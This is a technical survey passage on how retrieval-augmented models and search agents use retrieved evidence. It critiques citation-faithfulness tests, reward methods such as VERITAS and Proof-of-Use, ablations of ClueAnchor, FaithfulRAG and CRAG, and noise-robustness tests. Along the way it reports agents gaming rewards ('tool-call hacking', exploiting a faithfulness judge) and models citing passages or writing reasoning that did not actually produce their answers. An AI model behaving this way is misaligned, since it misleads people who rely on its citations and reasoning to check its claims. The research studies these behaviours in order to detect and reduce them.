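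The new citation may also be defensible. The prompt limited the model to answering from the passages, and a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" arguably supports the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

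Conversely, a citation that stays in place can be unfaithful. A model could answer every question from memory, then cite the passage that best supports each answer, and it would pass the planting test every time. The planting rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations. It measures how readily a model cites a passage because it contains copied words, and that behavior is a defect when readers rely on citations to check the system's claims.

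### Changing the cited fact

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the causal condition more directly, using entity substitution. They changed a value, usually a year, throughout the passages and counted a claim as coming from memory if the model still gave the original value. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, the share of such claims ranged from 1.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen2.5-14B at 13.3%.

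The four models with at least 3 billion parameters gave citations for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. None of the citations for claims from memory could be right, since the edits had removed the original value from every passage. An entailment model did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

The first version of this test left the passage titles unchanged. A model could then read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and seem to answer from memory. Editing the titles too, and dropping questions that contained the value, roughly halved the measured rates. Other substitution tests may have the same problem.

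The rate also depends on how implausible the new value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the edit moved the year by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's responses gave the value from the edited passage but also included the original value and a warning that the source seemed wrong.

Even this test can't classify an ordinary citation when the passage and the model's memory agree. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims. It followed the edited passage on 191 of those. In the unedited run, those 191 answers could have come from memory, the passage or both.

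van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that researchers need to look inside the model, because it can write the same text whether or not it used the document. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PopQA questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation instead of ending the sentence.

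The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the entity in the question also appeared in that document. Its internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the citation-favouring components by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had wrongly omitted. The amplification had almost no effect on whether its answers were correct.

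This fits the planting results, since both suggest that the model chooses citations partly by surface matching. Van Dort and Heuss go further and suggest that citing runs in parallel with answering. But they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may share more than these results show. They also located the components using one small model with a single document per prompt.

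### Checking an agent's written reasoning

Search agents usually write some reasoning before each search and before the final answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, score three links in this text:

- Think–search: whether the reasoning just before a search gives a reason for it.
- Information–think: whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results.
- Think–answer: whether the last block of reasoning supports the final answer.

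An entailment model scores the first link, a language model scores the second, and the third requires the answer to appear word for word in the reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Search-R1 used the retrieved information properly in 56% of cases on HotpotQA, and ReSearch did so in 59%.

Xu and colleagues then developed VERITAS, a training method that adds small rewards for these links to the usual reward for a correct answer. They did not reward the think–search link because existing agents already scored well on it. The table shows averages over seven question-answering datasets.

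| Training | Exact match | Think–search | Information–think | Think–answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 84.6% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1 with a reward for correct format | 43.6% | 76.4% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| VERITAS, information–think reward | 44.7% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| VERITAS, both rewards | 44.5% | 85.6% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The agent with the format reward often wrote nothing about its search results and went straight to the next query. It kept searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer, so the answer rarely appeared in its last block of reasoning. Yet its accuracy did not fall. It scored 49% on NQ, compared with 13% for a model without retrieval, so it must have used the retrieved text. A low faithfulness score can therefore mean that the agent used the evidence without writing about it.

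*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. In faithful reasoning, the written text *C* should determine the answer *A*, and it should contain everything in the prompt *P* that bears on the answer. The second condition means that the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer to someone who has read the reasoning:

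$$I(A; P \mid C) \approx 0$$

The VERITAS scores check whether neighbouring pieces of text agree, so an agent that settles on an answer first and then writes a consistent justification can get full marks. Corrupting the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes would test more directly whether the agent used it.

The improvement in the information–think score from 60.8% to 69.7% also needs an independent check, because Xu and colleagues used the same model to give the rewards and to score the results. They had trained this smaller model to imitate a Claude judge, and it agreed with one author's labels on 91 of 100 examples. However, agents can learn to exploit a judge's particular mistakes during training.

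They found signs of such gaming. When they used the information–think reward from the start, the score rose to 76.6% but accuracy dropped to 43.3%, so they introduced the reward gradually after the first pass through the training data. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) also reports gains in accuracy and judged faithfulness from a similar mix of rewards, in models with at least 1.5 billion parameters.

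### Rewarding reasoning that responds to the evidence

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses "tool-call hacking", in which an agent earns rewards for well-formed searches and correct answers without basing its reasoning on the search results. The Proof-of-Use method gives each search result an identifier. Before reasoning about the results, the agent must declare whether they were helpful and list the identifiers of those it relied on.

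The trainer then rewards the agent if its declaration responds to the evidence. If the agent declared the results helpful, the trainer replaces the cited ones with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, gives a reward of 0.6. If the agent declared the results unhelpful, the trainer replaces one with a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the same probability. The trainer also rewards valid citations, answers supported by the cited text, and correct answers, giving correctness more weight as training goes on.

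This causal test covers only the agent's declaration of whether text is helpful. An agent could learn to recognise off-topic text, declare it unhelpful and still answer from memory. The added passage is also written by a language model and may be false, so rewarding the agent for calling it helpful teaches the agent to rely on whether text looks relevant. The planting test exploits this kind of surface cue.

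Proof-of-Use scored 54.9 F1 on HotpotQA and 55.7 on PopQA, compared with 50.3 and 51.1 for DeepResearcher+, an agent that had the same tools but was rewarded only for format and correct answers. DeepResearcher+ used web search for 94.6% of its tool calls and the web browser for only 3.2%, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign of tool-call hacking. But this shows only that the agent relied mainly on one tool, and it may still have used what its searches returned.

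In a more telling test, Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's entire output with the word "content". A DeepResearcher agent wrote that it had found the information, then moved on, while the Proof-of-Use agent called the result unhelpful and tried another tool. They report that this difference was typical, but they show only one example and don't report how often it occurred.

### Removing one article at a time

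Forecasting allows a finer test because the model outputs a probability, which can shift even if its answer doesn't. *CUE-R* (2026) notes that altering a piece of evidence can change the reasoning or confidence without changing whether the answer is correct. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts events from retrieved news articles. They removed one article at a time, generated three responses to each version of the prompt, and compared the change in the average forecast with the change in the written reasoning.

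Reasoning varies between runs even when the prompt stays the same, so they measured its change relative to that variation:

$$\text{reasoning change} = \text{sim}(\text{original}, \text{original}) - \text{sim}(\text{original}, \text{altered})$$

The first term is the average similarity between responses to the original prompt, and the second is their similarity to responses generated without the article. Similarity combines overlap in words and in sequences of characters.

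Across 1,303 removals, the rank correlation between the change in reasoning and the change in forecast was only 0.215. The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between runs of the same prompt.

Some of this mismatch could be noise. Sarfati and colleagues subtracted normal variation from the change in reasoning but not from the change in forecast. If repeated forecasts for the same prompt had a standard deviation of ten points, two averages of three forecasts would differ by more than five points about half the time, even with no article removed. Many of the 460 "high-impact" removals may therefore have had little effect, so we would not expect the reasoning to change. The similarity measure is also crude, because changing "likely" to "unlikely" reverses an argument but barely affects word overlap.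 The correlation of 0.215 shows that the reasoning is a poor guide to which articles mattered, but it probably understates the true relationship.

The model was much more likely to mention evidence that the researchers added. When they inserted one misleading article into each of 489 prompts, the model adopted the false evidence and mentioned it on 81.2% of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5%. The test design partly explains this difference, because a model can't mention an article that is missing from its prompt.

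A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations followed the changes in forecast more closely, with a correlation of 0.565. That figure combines removals with insertions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.215 for removals alone.

Sarfati and colleagues also had a 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often with reasoning, and its stated confidence hardly changed. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. They conclude that the model has mostly settled on its forecast before it starts to reason. The matching answers fit this view, but they would also occur if the model worked through the articles and arrived at its first guess again.

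## Removing components of a method: internal, external and anchored reasoning

Changing the passages shows how a finished model treats its evidence. Developers of a new method usually want to know which parts of it raised the score, so they run an ablation, removing one part at a time and measuring the change. They have to retrain the model to remove a part of its training, but they can switch off a step in the running system, such as a filter on the search results, and keep the same model. All of ClueAnchor's parts belong to training, which limits what its ablation can show about how the model uses its passages.

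### How ClueAnchor makes its training examples

ClueAnchor addresses cases where the search finds the right passage but the model overlooks it. In Chen and colleagues' example, the question is which animal's experiments gave crucial support to the human moon landing. One passage mentions that the Apollo mission benefited from early chimpanzee flights. Others describe the dog Laika and Soviet turtles, and the standard RAG model picks one of those animals instead.

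For each training question, the model that they are about to train writes three responses, each with some reasoning and a final answer:

- The internal response uses only the question, so the answer comes from memory.
- The external response uses the question and ten retrieved passages. The prompt allows the model to fall back on general knowledge if the passages are unrelated.
- The anchored response uses the question, the passages and a clue. To produce the clue, the model first sees the correct answer and copies out the sentences that support it. Chen and colleagues keep the clue only if the model then answers correctly with its help.

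A reward function scores each response by comparing its final answer with the correct one. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected example. Chen's team started with 20,000 questions from each of five training datasets and kept about a third of them, 33,632 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 35,397 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The last step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training on such pairs. For a question *q* with passages *D*, let *g*(*y*) be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of a response *y*:

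$$g(y) = \log P_\theta(y \mid q, D) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q, D)$$

Here *P*θ is the model in training and *P*ref is the same model before training. DPO minimises this loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big( \beta \, [\, g(y^+) - g(y^-) \,] \big)$$

The preferred response is *y*⁺ and the rejected one is *y*⁻. β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to its starting point, than the rejected one.

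Every probability in these formulas is conditioned only on the question and the passages. The model generated the anchored response with the help of a clue, but it learns to produce that response without one. It generated the internal response without any passages, and training makes that response more likely when the passages are present. So if memory gave the right answer and the passages led to a wrong one, the model learns to answer from memory even when it has the passages. This helps when the passages are misleading, but it teaches the model to ignore them. The reward depends only on the final answer, so nothing in training checks where the answer came from.

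After training, the three paths are gone. The finished model gets a question and ten passages, like any ordinary RAG system.

### What removing each path did

Chen and colleagues compared the full method with four reduced versions. Three drop one path each, and the fourth keeps the anchored path but gives the model the correct answer in place of the clue. The scores are average accuracy over ten test sets.

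| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ClueAnchor | 58.37 | | 54.39 | |
| No internal path | 50.75 | −7.62 | 52.31 | −2.08 |
| No external path | 49.86 | −8.51 | 51.69 | −2.70 |
| No anchored path | 57.65 | −0.72 | 53.72 | −0.67 |
| Bare answer instead of clue | 56.26 | −2.11 | 50.41 | −3.98 |

The anchored path is ClueAnchor's main new idea, but removing it lowers performance the least. Without it, both models keep about four-fifths of the full method's lead over the best competing method in the paper.

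Chen's team report that removing the anchored path hurts most on multi-hop questions such as those in HotpotQA. The Llama results don't fit this, since accuracy fell by 0.30 points on HotpotQA and 0.20 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but by 1.30 on PopQA, whose questions each ask for a single fact. The Qwen results fit better, because the largest drop, 1.77 points, was on 2WikiMultihopQA.

The changes don't add up to the full method's improvement, so they can't be read as each path's share of it. For Llama, the three removals lower the score by 16.85 points in total, although the full method is only 11.66 points better than ordinary retrieval. For Qwen, they lower it by 5.45 points, compared with an improvement of 8.92. Each path's contribution evidently depends on which other paths are present and on the base model.

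### Why the bare answer did worse than no hint

Replacing the clue with the bare answer lowered scores more than removing the anchored path altogether. Llama scored 57.65 without the anchored path and 56.26 when that path used the bare answer. For Qwen, the gap was 3.31 points.

The answer must have been available only during training, because a model that saw it at test time would score close to 100%. With the answer in its prompt, the model can write any plausible reasoning that leads to it and earn the same reward as for reasoning based on the passages. DPO then makes such reasoning more likely when the prompt contains no answer, so the model may learn to assert things the passages don't support. Giving the model the bare answer also produces correct responses to questions whose passages don't contain the answer. The clue path should produce fewer of these, because the model has to copy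 its clue from the passages.

Chen and colleagues instead conclude that the model struggles to find the relevant content without a clue. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the bare-answer version also scored lower than the version with no anchored path, which had no clues either. The drops of 2.11 and 3.98 points come from replacing the clue with a harmful substitute, so the drops of 0.72 and 0.67 are the better estimate of what the clue path adds.

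The clue probably gives the answer away in most cases. Chen's team say that they prevented the model from restating the answer in the clue, but the prompt they print has no such rule. It requires the supporting sentences word for word, and a sentence that supports a factual answer will usually contain it. In the moon-landing illustration, the clue is the phrase about "early chimpanzee flight experiments", and the answer is chimpanzees. The real difference between the two hints is probably that the clue also shows where the answer is in the passages.

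### Removing a path also changes the training data

A question yields a training pair only if one response is better than another, so removing a reasoning path also removes questions from the training data. The table below assumes that the reward depends only on whether a response is right, that each path gives one response, and that the anchored response is right. The check on clues makes this last assumption likely to hold.

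| Internal response | External response | Anchored response | The question gives no pair without the |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | external path |
| wrong | right | right | internal path |
| wrong | wrong | right | anchored path |

Removing each path takes a different kind of question out of the training data. Without the anchored path, the model never trains on questions it answered wrongly both from memory and from the passages. Removing the internal path takes out the questions it answered wrongly from memory but correctly from the passages.

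If no clue passes the check, only the internal and external responses are left to compare. Removing either one then leaves no pair, while removing the anchored path changes nothing. Removing the internal or external path may therefore reduce performance more partly because it removes more training data. Chen and colleagues report the number of training examples only for the full method, so the size of this effect is unknown.

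The external response is also the only one that the model writes with the same information it will have at test time. Without it, training never penalises the mistakes the model makes when it has passages but no clue. This could explain why removing the external response lowers both models' performance the most.

Chen's team instead attribute the large drop to the critical role of retrieved evidence, but every version in the table uses retrieved evidence. When they removed the external path, the model still had passages in its prompt during training and when writing anchored responses, and it received ten passages for each test question. The drop therefore shows that external responses are useful training examples, but not that the finished model uses its passages. A model that had become better at recalling facts or at stating answers in the expected format could produce the same numbers.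 In one of their case studies, Chen's team note that ClueAnchor follows the expected answer format better than other methods.

Testing the finished model requires changing its evidence at test time. The paper's noise tests do this by replacing relevant passages with irrelevant ones, but they cover only the full method, not the versions with a path removed.

### Whether 0.72 points is more than noise

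A different sample of test questions would have given slightly different scores. If *p*ⱼ is the accuracy on test set *j* and *n*ⱼ is its number of questions, the standard error of the ten-set average is:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{10} \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{p_j (1 - p_j)}{n_j}}$$

Eight of the sets have 3,000 questions, WebQuestions has 2,032 and MuSiQue has 2,417. The full Llama version has a standard error of 0.28 points, so its 95% margin of error is about ±0.55 points. The margin for Qwen is the same.

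The score without the anchored path has its own error, so the drop of 0.72 points should be compared with the margin for the difference between the two scores, not with the 0.55-point margin for one score. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the margin for their difference would be 0.55 × √2, or about 0.77 points, which is slightly more than the drop.

However, both versions answered the same questions, so a sample that happened to be easy would have raised both scores. A paired comparison takes this into account. It depends on *d*ⱼ, the share of questions in each set that exactly one of the two versions gets right:

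$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{1}{10} \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{d_j}{n_j}}$$

The margin is 0.37 points if the versions disagree on 10% of questions and 0.52 if they disagree on 20%. It reaches 0.72 only if they disagree on about 38%, which would be a lot for two versions of the same model with similar training. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the versions disagree, but the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the drop.

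Training is also partly random, since changing the random seed changes the order of the examples and therefore the resulting model. The paper gives one score per version and does not report how much scores vary between runs. If the average score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 0.72 points about 31% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, they would differ by that much about 1% of the time.

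Removing the anchored path lowered the score on nine of the ten test sets for each base model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten differences for each base model come from the same two training runs. If the full method had a lucky run, most of its ten scores would be slightly high. The similar result for the second base model is better evidence because it comes from separate runs. Even so, if the standard deviation is 0.5 points, two gaps that average 0.70 would arise by chance about one time in six.

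The clue path probably helps a little, but the evidence is weak. The drops of 7.62 and 8.51 points for Llama are far too large to come from the choice of test questions, though their exact size is less certain. The same removals lowered Qwen's scores by less than a third as much, and one bad training run for each Llama version could have inflated the Llama drops.

### What the clue-hit score measures

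Chen and colleagues also tried to measure directly whether the model finds the key evidence. For each test question, a model that is given the correct answer extracts a reference clue from the passages. The clue-hit score is the highest similarity between this clue and any sentence in the tested model's reasoning, measured with a retriever's embeddings. With Llama, ClueAnchor averages 86.77, compared with 81.12 for ordinary retrieval and 76.79 for RA-DIT, an earlier method that trains the model to answer directly.

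Like a support score, the clue-hit score doesn't show whether the model took an answer from the passages or remembered it. The reference clue comes from the correct answer and probably contains it, so a model that states the right answer in its reasoning will tend to score higher in both cases. The clue-hit score therefore partly measures accuracy again, and ClueAnchor is also the most accurate method in the comparison.

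Taking the highest similarity also favours long reasoning, since each extra sentence is another chance of a match. RA-DIT may score low more because it writes little reasoning than because of what it reads. ClueAnchor has a further advantage because it was trained on responses written around the same kind of clues, so its reasoning may resemble the reference clues in style even when it has picked the wrong fact.

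The scale is also hard to interpret because the paper gives no score for an irrelevant sentence from the same passages. The methods' averages all lie between about 76 and 88. A five-point difference would be substantial if an irrelevant sentence typically scored 75, but if it scored 40, all the methods would be close to the top of the scale.

The results also contain an error. For Llama, the Natural Questions and 2WikiMultihopQA columns are identical to two decimal places for all five methods, which can't plausibly be a coincidence. One column is most likely a copy of the other, and the Llama averages include the duplicate. The effect on the averages is probably small, because each column counts for a tenth of the average and the same two columns for Qwen differ, but by less than three points. In the published version, a chart of the 2WikiMultihopQA scores also shows 80.79 for one method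 where the table has 80.97.

Chen's team report the clue-hit score for ClueAnchor and four other methods, but not for any of the reduced versions. Including those versions would have given the most useful comparison, because if the anchored path teaches the model to find key evidence, the version trained without that path should score lower.

Several changes would make the score more informative. An evaluator could replace the generated clues with the sentences that HotpotQA's annotators marked as supporting each answer. Scoring only questions that both models answer correctly would reduce the effect of accuracy on the score. An evaluator could also subtract the model's similarity to irrelevant sentences from the same passages.

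### Removing parts of a running system

In other methods, the components run when the system answers a question, so researchers can remove them without retraining. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of prompts for cases where the retrieved passages contradict the model's memory. The model first lists the knowledge that the question requires, writes a short background text from memory, and breaks that text into facts. The system then selects the five chunks of the retrieved passages most similar to those facts. In the "self-think" stage, the model reasons from these chunks and consults the full passages if it needs more.

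The ablation uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four test sets. The last row below shows results for the ordinary prompt from the paper's main comparison, averaged over the same sets.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full FaithfulRAG | 81.9% |
| No list of required knowledge | 80.8% |
| No background text from memory | 80.0% |
| Selected chunks marked in the passages, no "think" stage | 75.2% |
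| Generic step-by-step prompt instead of guided reasoning | 76.0% |
| Selected chunks placed before the passages, no self-think at all | 59.8% |
| Ordinary prompt with the passages | 67.0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute a drop of 22.2 points to the removal of self-think. But the substitute they used in its place scored about seven points lower than ordinary prompting with the passages, so it did harm, as ClueAnchor's bare answer did. The full method's gain over ordinary prompting accounts for about 15 of the 22.2 points. The ordinary prompt also included worked examples, while the printed prompt for the substitute has none, which may explain part of the seven-point gap.

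They also conclude that the parts work in synergy. For two parts A and B, this claim can be checked by removing them separately and then together:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{cost}(A) + \text{cost}(B) - \text{cost}(A \text{ and } B)$$

A positive interaction means that the parts depend on each other, so removing one makes the other less useful. A negative interaction means that each part can partly make up for the loss of the other. Zhang et al. claim synergy between the stages that extract facts from memory and the self-think stage, but they never removed both. Their closest test was within self-think, where removing each half separately lowered the score by 6.7 and 5.9 points and removing both lowered it by 22.2. The interaction is −9.6, which suggests overlap rather than synergy, though even this is uncertain because each removal used a different substitute prompt.

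The smaller differences come from only a few questions. The scores on RealtimeQA, one of the four sets, are all consistent with a test of 113 questions. Leaving out the background text lowered the RealtimeQA score from 81.4% to 77.9%, a difference of four questions. This accounts for almost half of the drop in the overall average.

FaithfulRAG's ablation shows more than ClueAnchor's about how much a model uses the evidence. Most of its test passages contain altered facts, and an answer counts as correct only if it agrees with the passage. Without passages, the same Llama model scored between 8% and 28% on the four test sets, so a version with a high score must be taking many of its answers from the passages.

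*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied CRAG, a method that checks search results before passing them to the language model. A small model scores each retrieved document for relevance. If at least one score is high, CRAG keeps the documents and filters out their irrelevant parts (the "correct" action). If all the scores are low, it discards the documents and searches the web ("incorrect"). Otherwise, it uses both sources ("ambiguous"). In CRAG, unlike in ClueAnchor, "internal knowledge" means filtered text from the original documents and "external knowledge" means text from the web.

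The table shows accuracy on 1,399 PopQA questions for LLaMA2-7B and for a version that another team trained for the Self-RAG method.

| Version | LLaMA2-7B | Self-RAG's LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full CRAG | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| No "correct" action | 53.2% | 58.3% |
| No "incorrect" action | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| No "ambiguous" action | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| "Ambiguous" action for every question | 52.7% | 58.0% |
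| Ordinary RAG with web search added | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Ordinary RAG | 50.5% | 52.8% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that every action contributes, but removing the "incorrect" action changed the score by a net seven questions for one model and four for the other. A net change of seven would be statistically significant only if the two versions disagreed on no more than about 12 of the 1,399 questions.

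The removal is also only partial. When Yan's team removed the "correct" or "incorrect" action, the affected questions received the "ambiguous" action instead. A question that would have triggered a web search still triggered one, and the results were combined with filtered text from the original documents. The small drop therefore shows that keeping the poor documents alongside the web results does little harm, not that web search is unimportant.

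The fifth row is a better test of the main idea. It removes the choice between actions by giving every question both sources, which lowers the scores by 2.2 and 1.8 points. The sixth row is a control that many ablations lack. CRAG could have beaten ordinary RAG simply because it can search the web, so this row shows ordinary RAG with the same access. Web access closed 1.7 of the 4.4-point gap for LLaMA2-7B and 1.0 of the 7.0-point gap for the other model.

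Switching off a component in a running system takes little compute and avoids the randomness of retraining, but the other components stay as they were. For instance, CRAG's relevance thresholds suit a system with three actions and may not be the best for one with two. Retraining lets the model adapt to the loss of a component, which is a fairer test of the reduced system but introduces random variation and changes to the training data.

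### A better ablation for ClueAnchor

A stronger test of the anchored path would keep everything else about the training the same. When the experimenters remove the path, they should sample a second external response in its place, so every question still has three candidates. They should also report the number of training pairs for each version and repeat the comparison with equal numbers. If the full method loses its advantage when the numbers are equal, the anchored path helps by producing more usable pairs, which is not the benefit that Chen and colleagues describe.

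Ablation studies also need a sham component, which keeps the extra step but leaves out the ingredient that supposedly makes it work, like a placebo in a drug trial. Different shams test different explanations of why the step helps.

| Replacement for the anchored response | What a score as high as the full method's would mean |
|---|---|
| External responses, sampled until one is correct | The benefit comes from having another correct response |
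| A response guided by a random sentence from the passages, sampled until correct | The content of the clue doesn't matter |
| A response guided by a sentence that the model chose without seeing the answer | Seeing the answer isn't necessary |
| A response guided by the real clue with the answer blanked out | The clue works by its location or context, not by giving the answer away |

The first sham is probably the most important. ClueAnchor keeps only clues that lead to a correct answer, so its anchored path partly serves to find correct responses to hard questions. Repeated sampling can find them too, although it will fail on some questions and take more computing time. One comparison should use only the questions where both approaches succeed, and a second should use all the questions.

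Removing two paths together would show how they interact. The experimenters could keep three candidates in every version and train on all seven combinations of the internal, external and anchored paths, including versions in which all three candidates come from one path. The interaction formula would then show whether the large drops for Llama arise because the internal and external paths depend on each other.

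Each version needs several training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, detecting a true difference of 0.7 points with 80% power takes about eight runs per version. If it is 0.25 points, two are enough. Chen and colleagues report about six hours of training per run and ten hours to construct the data, so eight runs each of two versions would take roughly 96 hours of training with fixed data. Running three seeds of the full method first would take less compute and give a rough idea of the variation. The analysis should compare the versions question by question and treat both the training runs and the questions as sources of error.

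Finally, the experimenters should test every retrained version with altered evidence, as Chen, Zhang and Cai did with their medical agents. The experimenters could take questions that the full method and the version without the anchored path both answer correctly, then delete the supporting passages or change the answer in them. If the anchored path teaches a model to rely on its evidence, the full method should follow the edited passages more often, even where the two versions were equally accurate before the edits.

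## Measuring robustness to irrelevant, missing and misleading passages

Evaluators measure robustness by making controlled changes to the retrieved passages and comparing accuracy before and after. The right response depends on the change. A model can ignore an irrelevant passage. If the evidence is missing, the model has to answer from memory or decline. If a passage is false, the model may have to reject text that looks like an answer.

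### Replacing passages and adding noise beside them

Chen and colleagues tested ClueAnchor with two kinds of noise. In the replacement test, they swapped a growing share of each question's passages for irrelevant ones, up to 80%. In the addition test, they kept the original passages and appended irrelevant ones, up to 100%, which presumably means one for each original. Both tests add distraction, but only replacement removes evidence.

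The table shows average accuracy over the ten test sets with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RAG-DDR is an earlier method that also trains a model to prefer its better responses.

| Method | Original passages | 80% replaced | 100% noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 46.71 | 41.77 | 46.81 |
| RAG-DDR | 54.56 | 50.25 | 53.70 |
| ClueAnchor | 58.37 | 54.55 | 57.89 |

Replacing 80% of the passages lowered ClueAnchor's score by 3.8 points, RAG-DDR's by 4.3 and ordinary RAG's by 4.9. Adding noise barely lowered the scores, so most of the drop in the replacement test came from losing evidence rather than from distraction.

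Chen and colleagues conclude that ClueAnchor resists noise better than RAG-DDR, because its lead grows as they replace more passages. With Llama, the lead grew only from 3.8 to 4.3 points. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ClueAnchor lost 5.2 points, RAG-DDR lost 5.4 and ordinary RAG lost 5.3. ClueAnchor is more accurate than the others at every noise level, but the evidence that noise hurts it less is weak.

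They also suggest that ordinary RAG is stable under added noise because it may not use its passages effectively. That doesn't fit their results on PopQA, where passages raised the base model's accuracy from 26% to 49%. The noise may have been easy to ignore. Chen and colleagues don't say how they chose the irrelevant passages, and a random passage distracts much less than one on the same topic. For the question about Michael Shelley's occupation, an article about turtles would probably do no harm, but the biography of the other Michael Shelley changed GPT-3's answer.

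### Why a flat curve may not show robustness

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table compares ClueAnchor's scores with those of the untrained Llama model answering from the question alone.

| Dataset | Untrained model, no passages | ClueAnchor, original passages | ClueAnchor, 80% replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70.90 | 83.33 | 82.00 | 1.33 |
| SearchQA | 69.77 | 82.80 | 81.53 | 1.27 |
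| WebQuestions | 38.05 | 48.90 | 49.50 | −0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 32.97 | 61.03 | 56.03 | 5.00 |
| PopQA | 25.90 | 62.60 | 53.87 | 8.73 |
| MuSiQue | 8.54 | 24.67 | 21.42 | 3.25 |

ClueAnchor lost 8.7 points on PopQA and 1.3 on TriviaQA when noise replaced evidence in its passages. The untrained model already answered 71% of the TriviaQA questions without any passages, so most of the answers there didn't need that evidence. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that ClueAnchor handles noise better on TriviaQA, since a model that ignored its passages completely would lose no points.

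A curve can also look flat because the model answered few questions correctly to begin with. The drop on MuSiQue is less than half the drop on PopQA, but the two are almost the same as a share of the starting score, at 13% and 14%.

PopQA gives the most informative curve because its questions depend most on retrieval. On PopQA, ordinary RAG fell 8.1 points, from 48.9 to 40.8, and ClueAnchor fell slightly more. With only a fifth of the original passages left, ordinary RAG kept about two-thirds of the benefit of retrieval. If each answer appeared in just one passage and Chen and colleagues had picked the passages to replace at random, only about a fifth of the benefit should have survived. Either several passages often contained the answer, or Chen and colleagues left the highest-ranked ones in place. They don't say which passages they replaced.

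The share of passages replaced is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the model has lost. An evaluator can control that loss better by finding and replacing the passages that support the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes PFaithBench, a benchmark that does this for multi-hop questions by replacing one of the supporting passages with an irrelevant one. The remaining passages are still relevant but no longer sufficient, which is probably harder for a model to notice than a set of passages on unrelated subjects.

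ClueAnchor's test also needs a run with every passage replaced by an irrelevant one. Comparing that run's score with the trained model's score from the question alone would show whether irrelevant text itself does harm, since neither run would include evidence. Chen and colleagues report a question-alone score only for the untrained model.

### Splitting questions by whether the answer was retrieved

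Noise also occurs naturally, because the retriever sometimes fails. Without altering any passages, Chen and colleagues split their test questions into those for which at least one passage includes the correct answer and those for which none does. They also report accuracy on the questions that a model can answer without passages, a set that overlaps with both groups. The averages for Llama follow.

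| Questions | Ordinary RAG | RAG-DDR | ClueAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage contains the answer | 67.27 | 74.90 | 81.36 |
| No passage contains the answer | 19.48 | 27.56 | 28.76 |
| Answerable without passages | 76.74 | 86.71 | 90.03 |

ClueAnchor beats RAG-DDR by 6.5 points when the passages contain the answer and by 1.2 points when they don't, so most of its advantage comes from reading good evidence rather than from coping with failed searches.

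ClueAnchor scores 9.3 points higher than ordinary RAG even when no passage contains the answer, so it can't have copied those answers from the text. It may have inferred some of them from partial evidence, or its training may have made it more likely to answer from memory, since the preferred examples include answers that the model wrote without passages. Answering in the expected format may also explain part of the gain.

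The last row measures a different kind of robustness, how often retrieval spoils answers the model already had. Ordinary RAG lost 23% of them and ClueAnchor lost 10%. As with Pandey's known questions, part of each loss would probably occur without retrieval. But that part should be similar for both methods, so the difference is good evidence that ClueAnchor protects existing answers better.

The split also helps to explain the flat TriviaQA curve. If *x* is the share of questions with the answer in a passage, ordinary RAG's overall score is the weighted average of its scores in the first two groups:

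$$75.63 = 89.26\,x + 62.44\,(1 - x)$$

This gives *x* ≈ 0.49, so about half of the TriviaQA questions had no passage containing the answer even before Chen and colleagues added noise. For those questions, replacing passages could not remove the answer. The same calculation gives 0.69 for PopQA.

These shares are approximate as a measure of available evidence, because they rely on matching the answer string.

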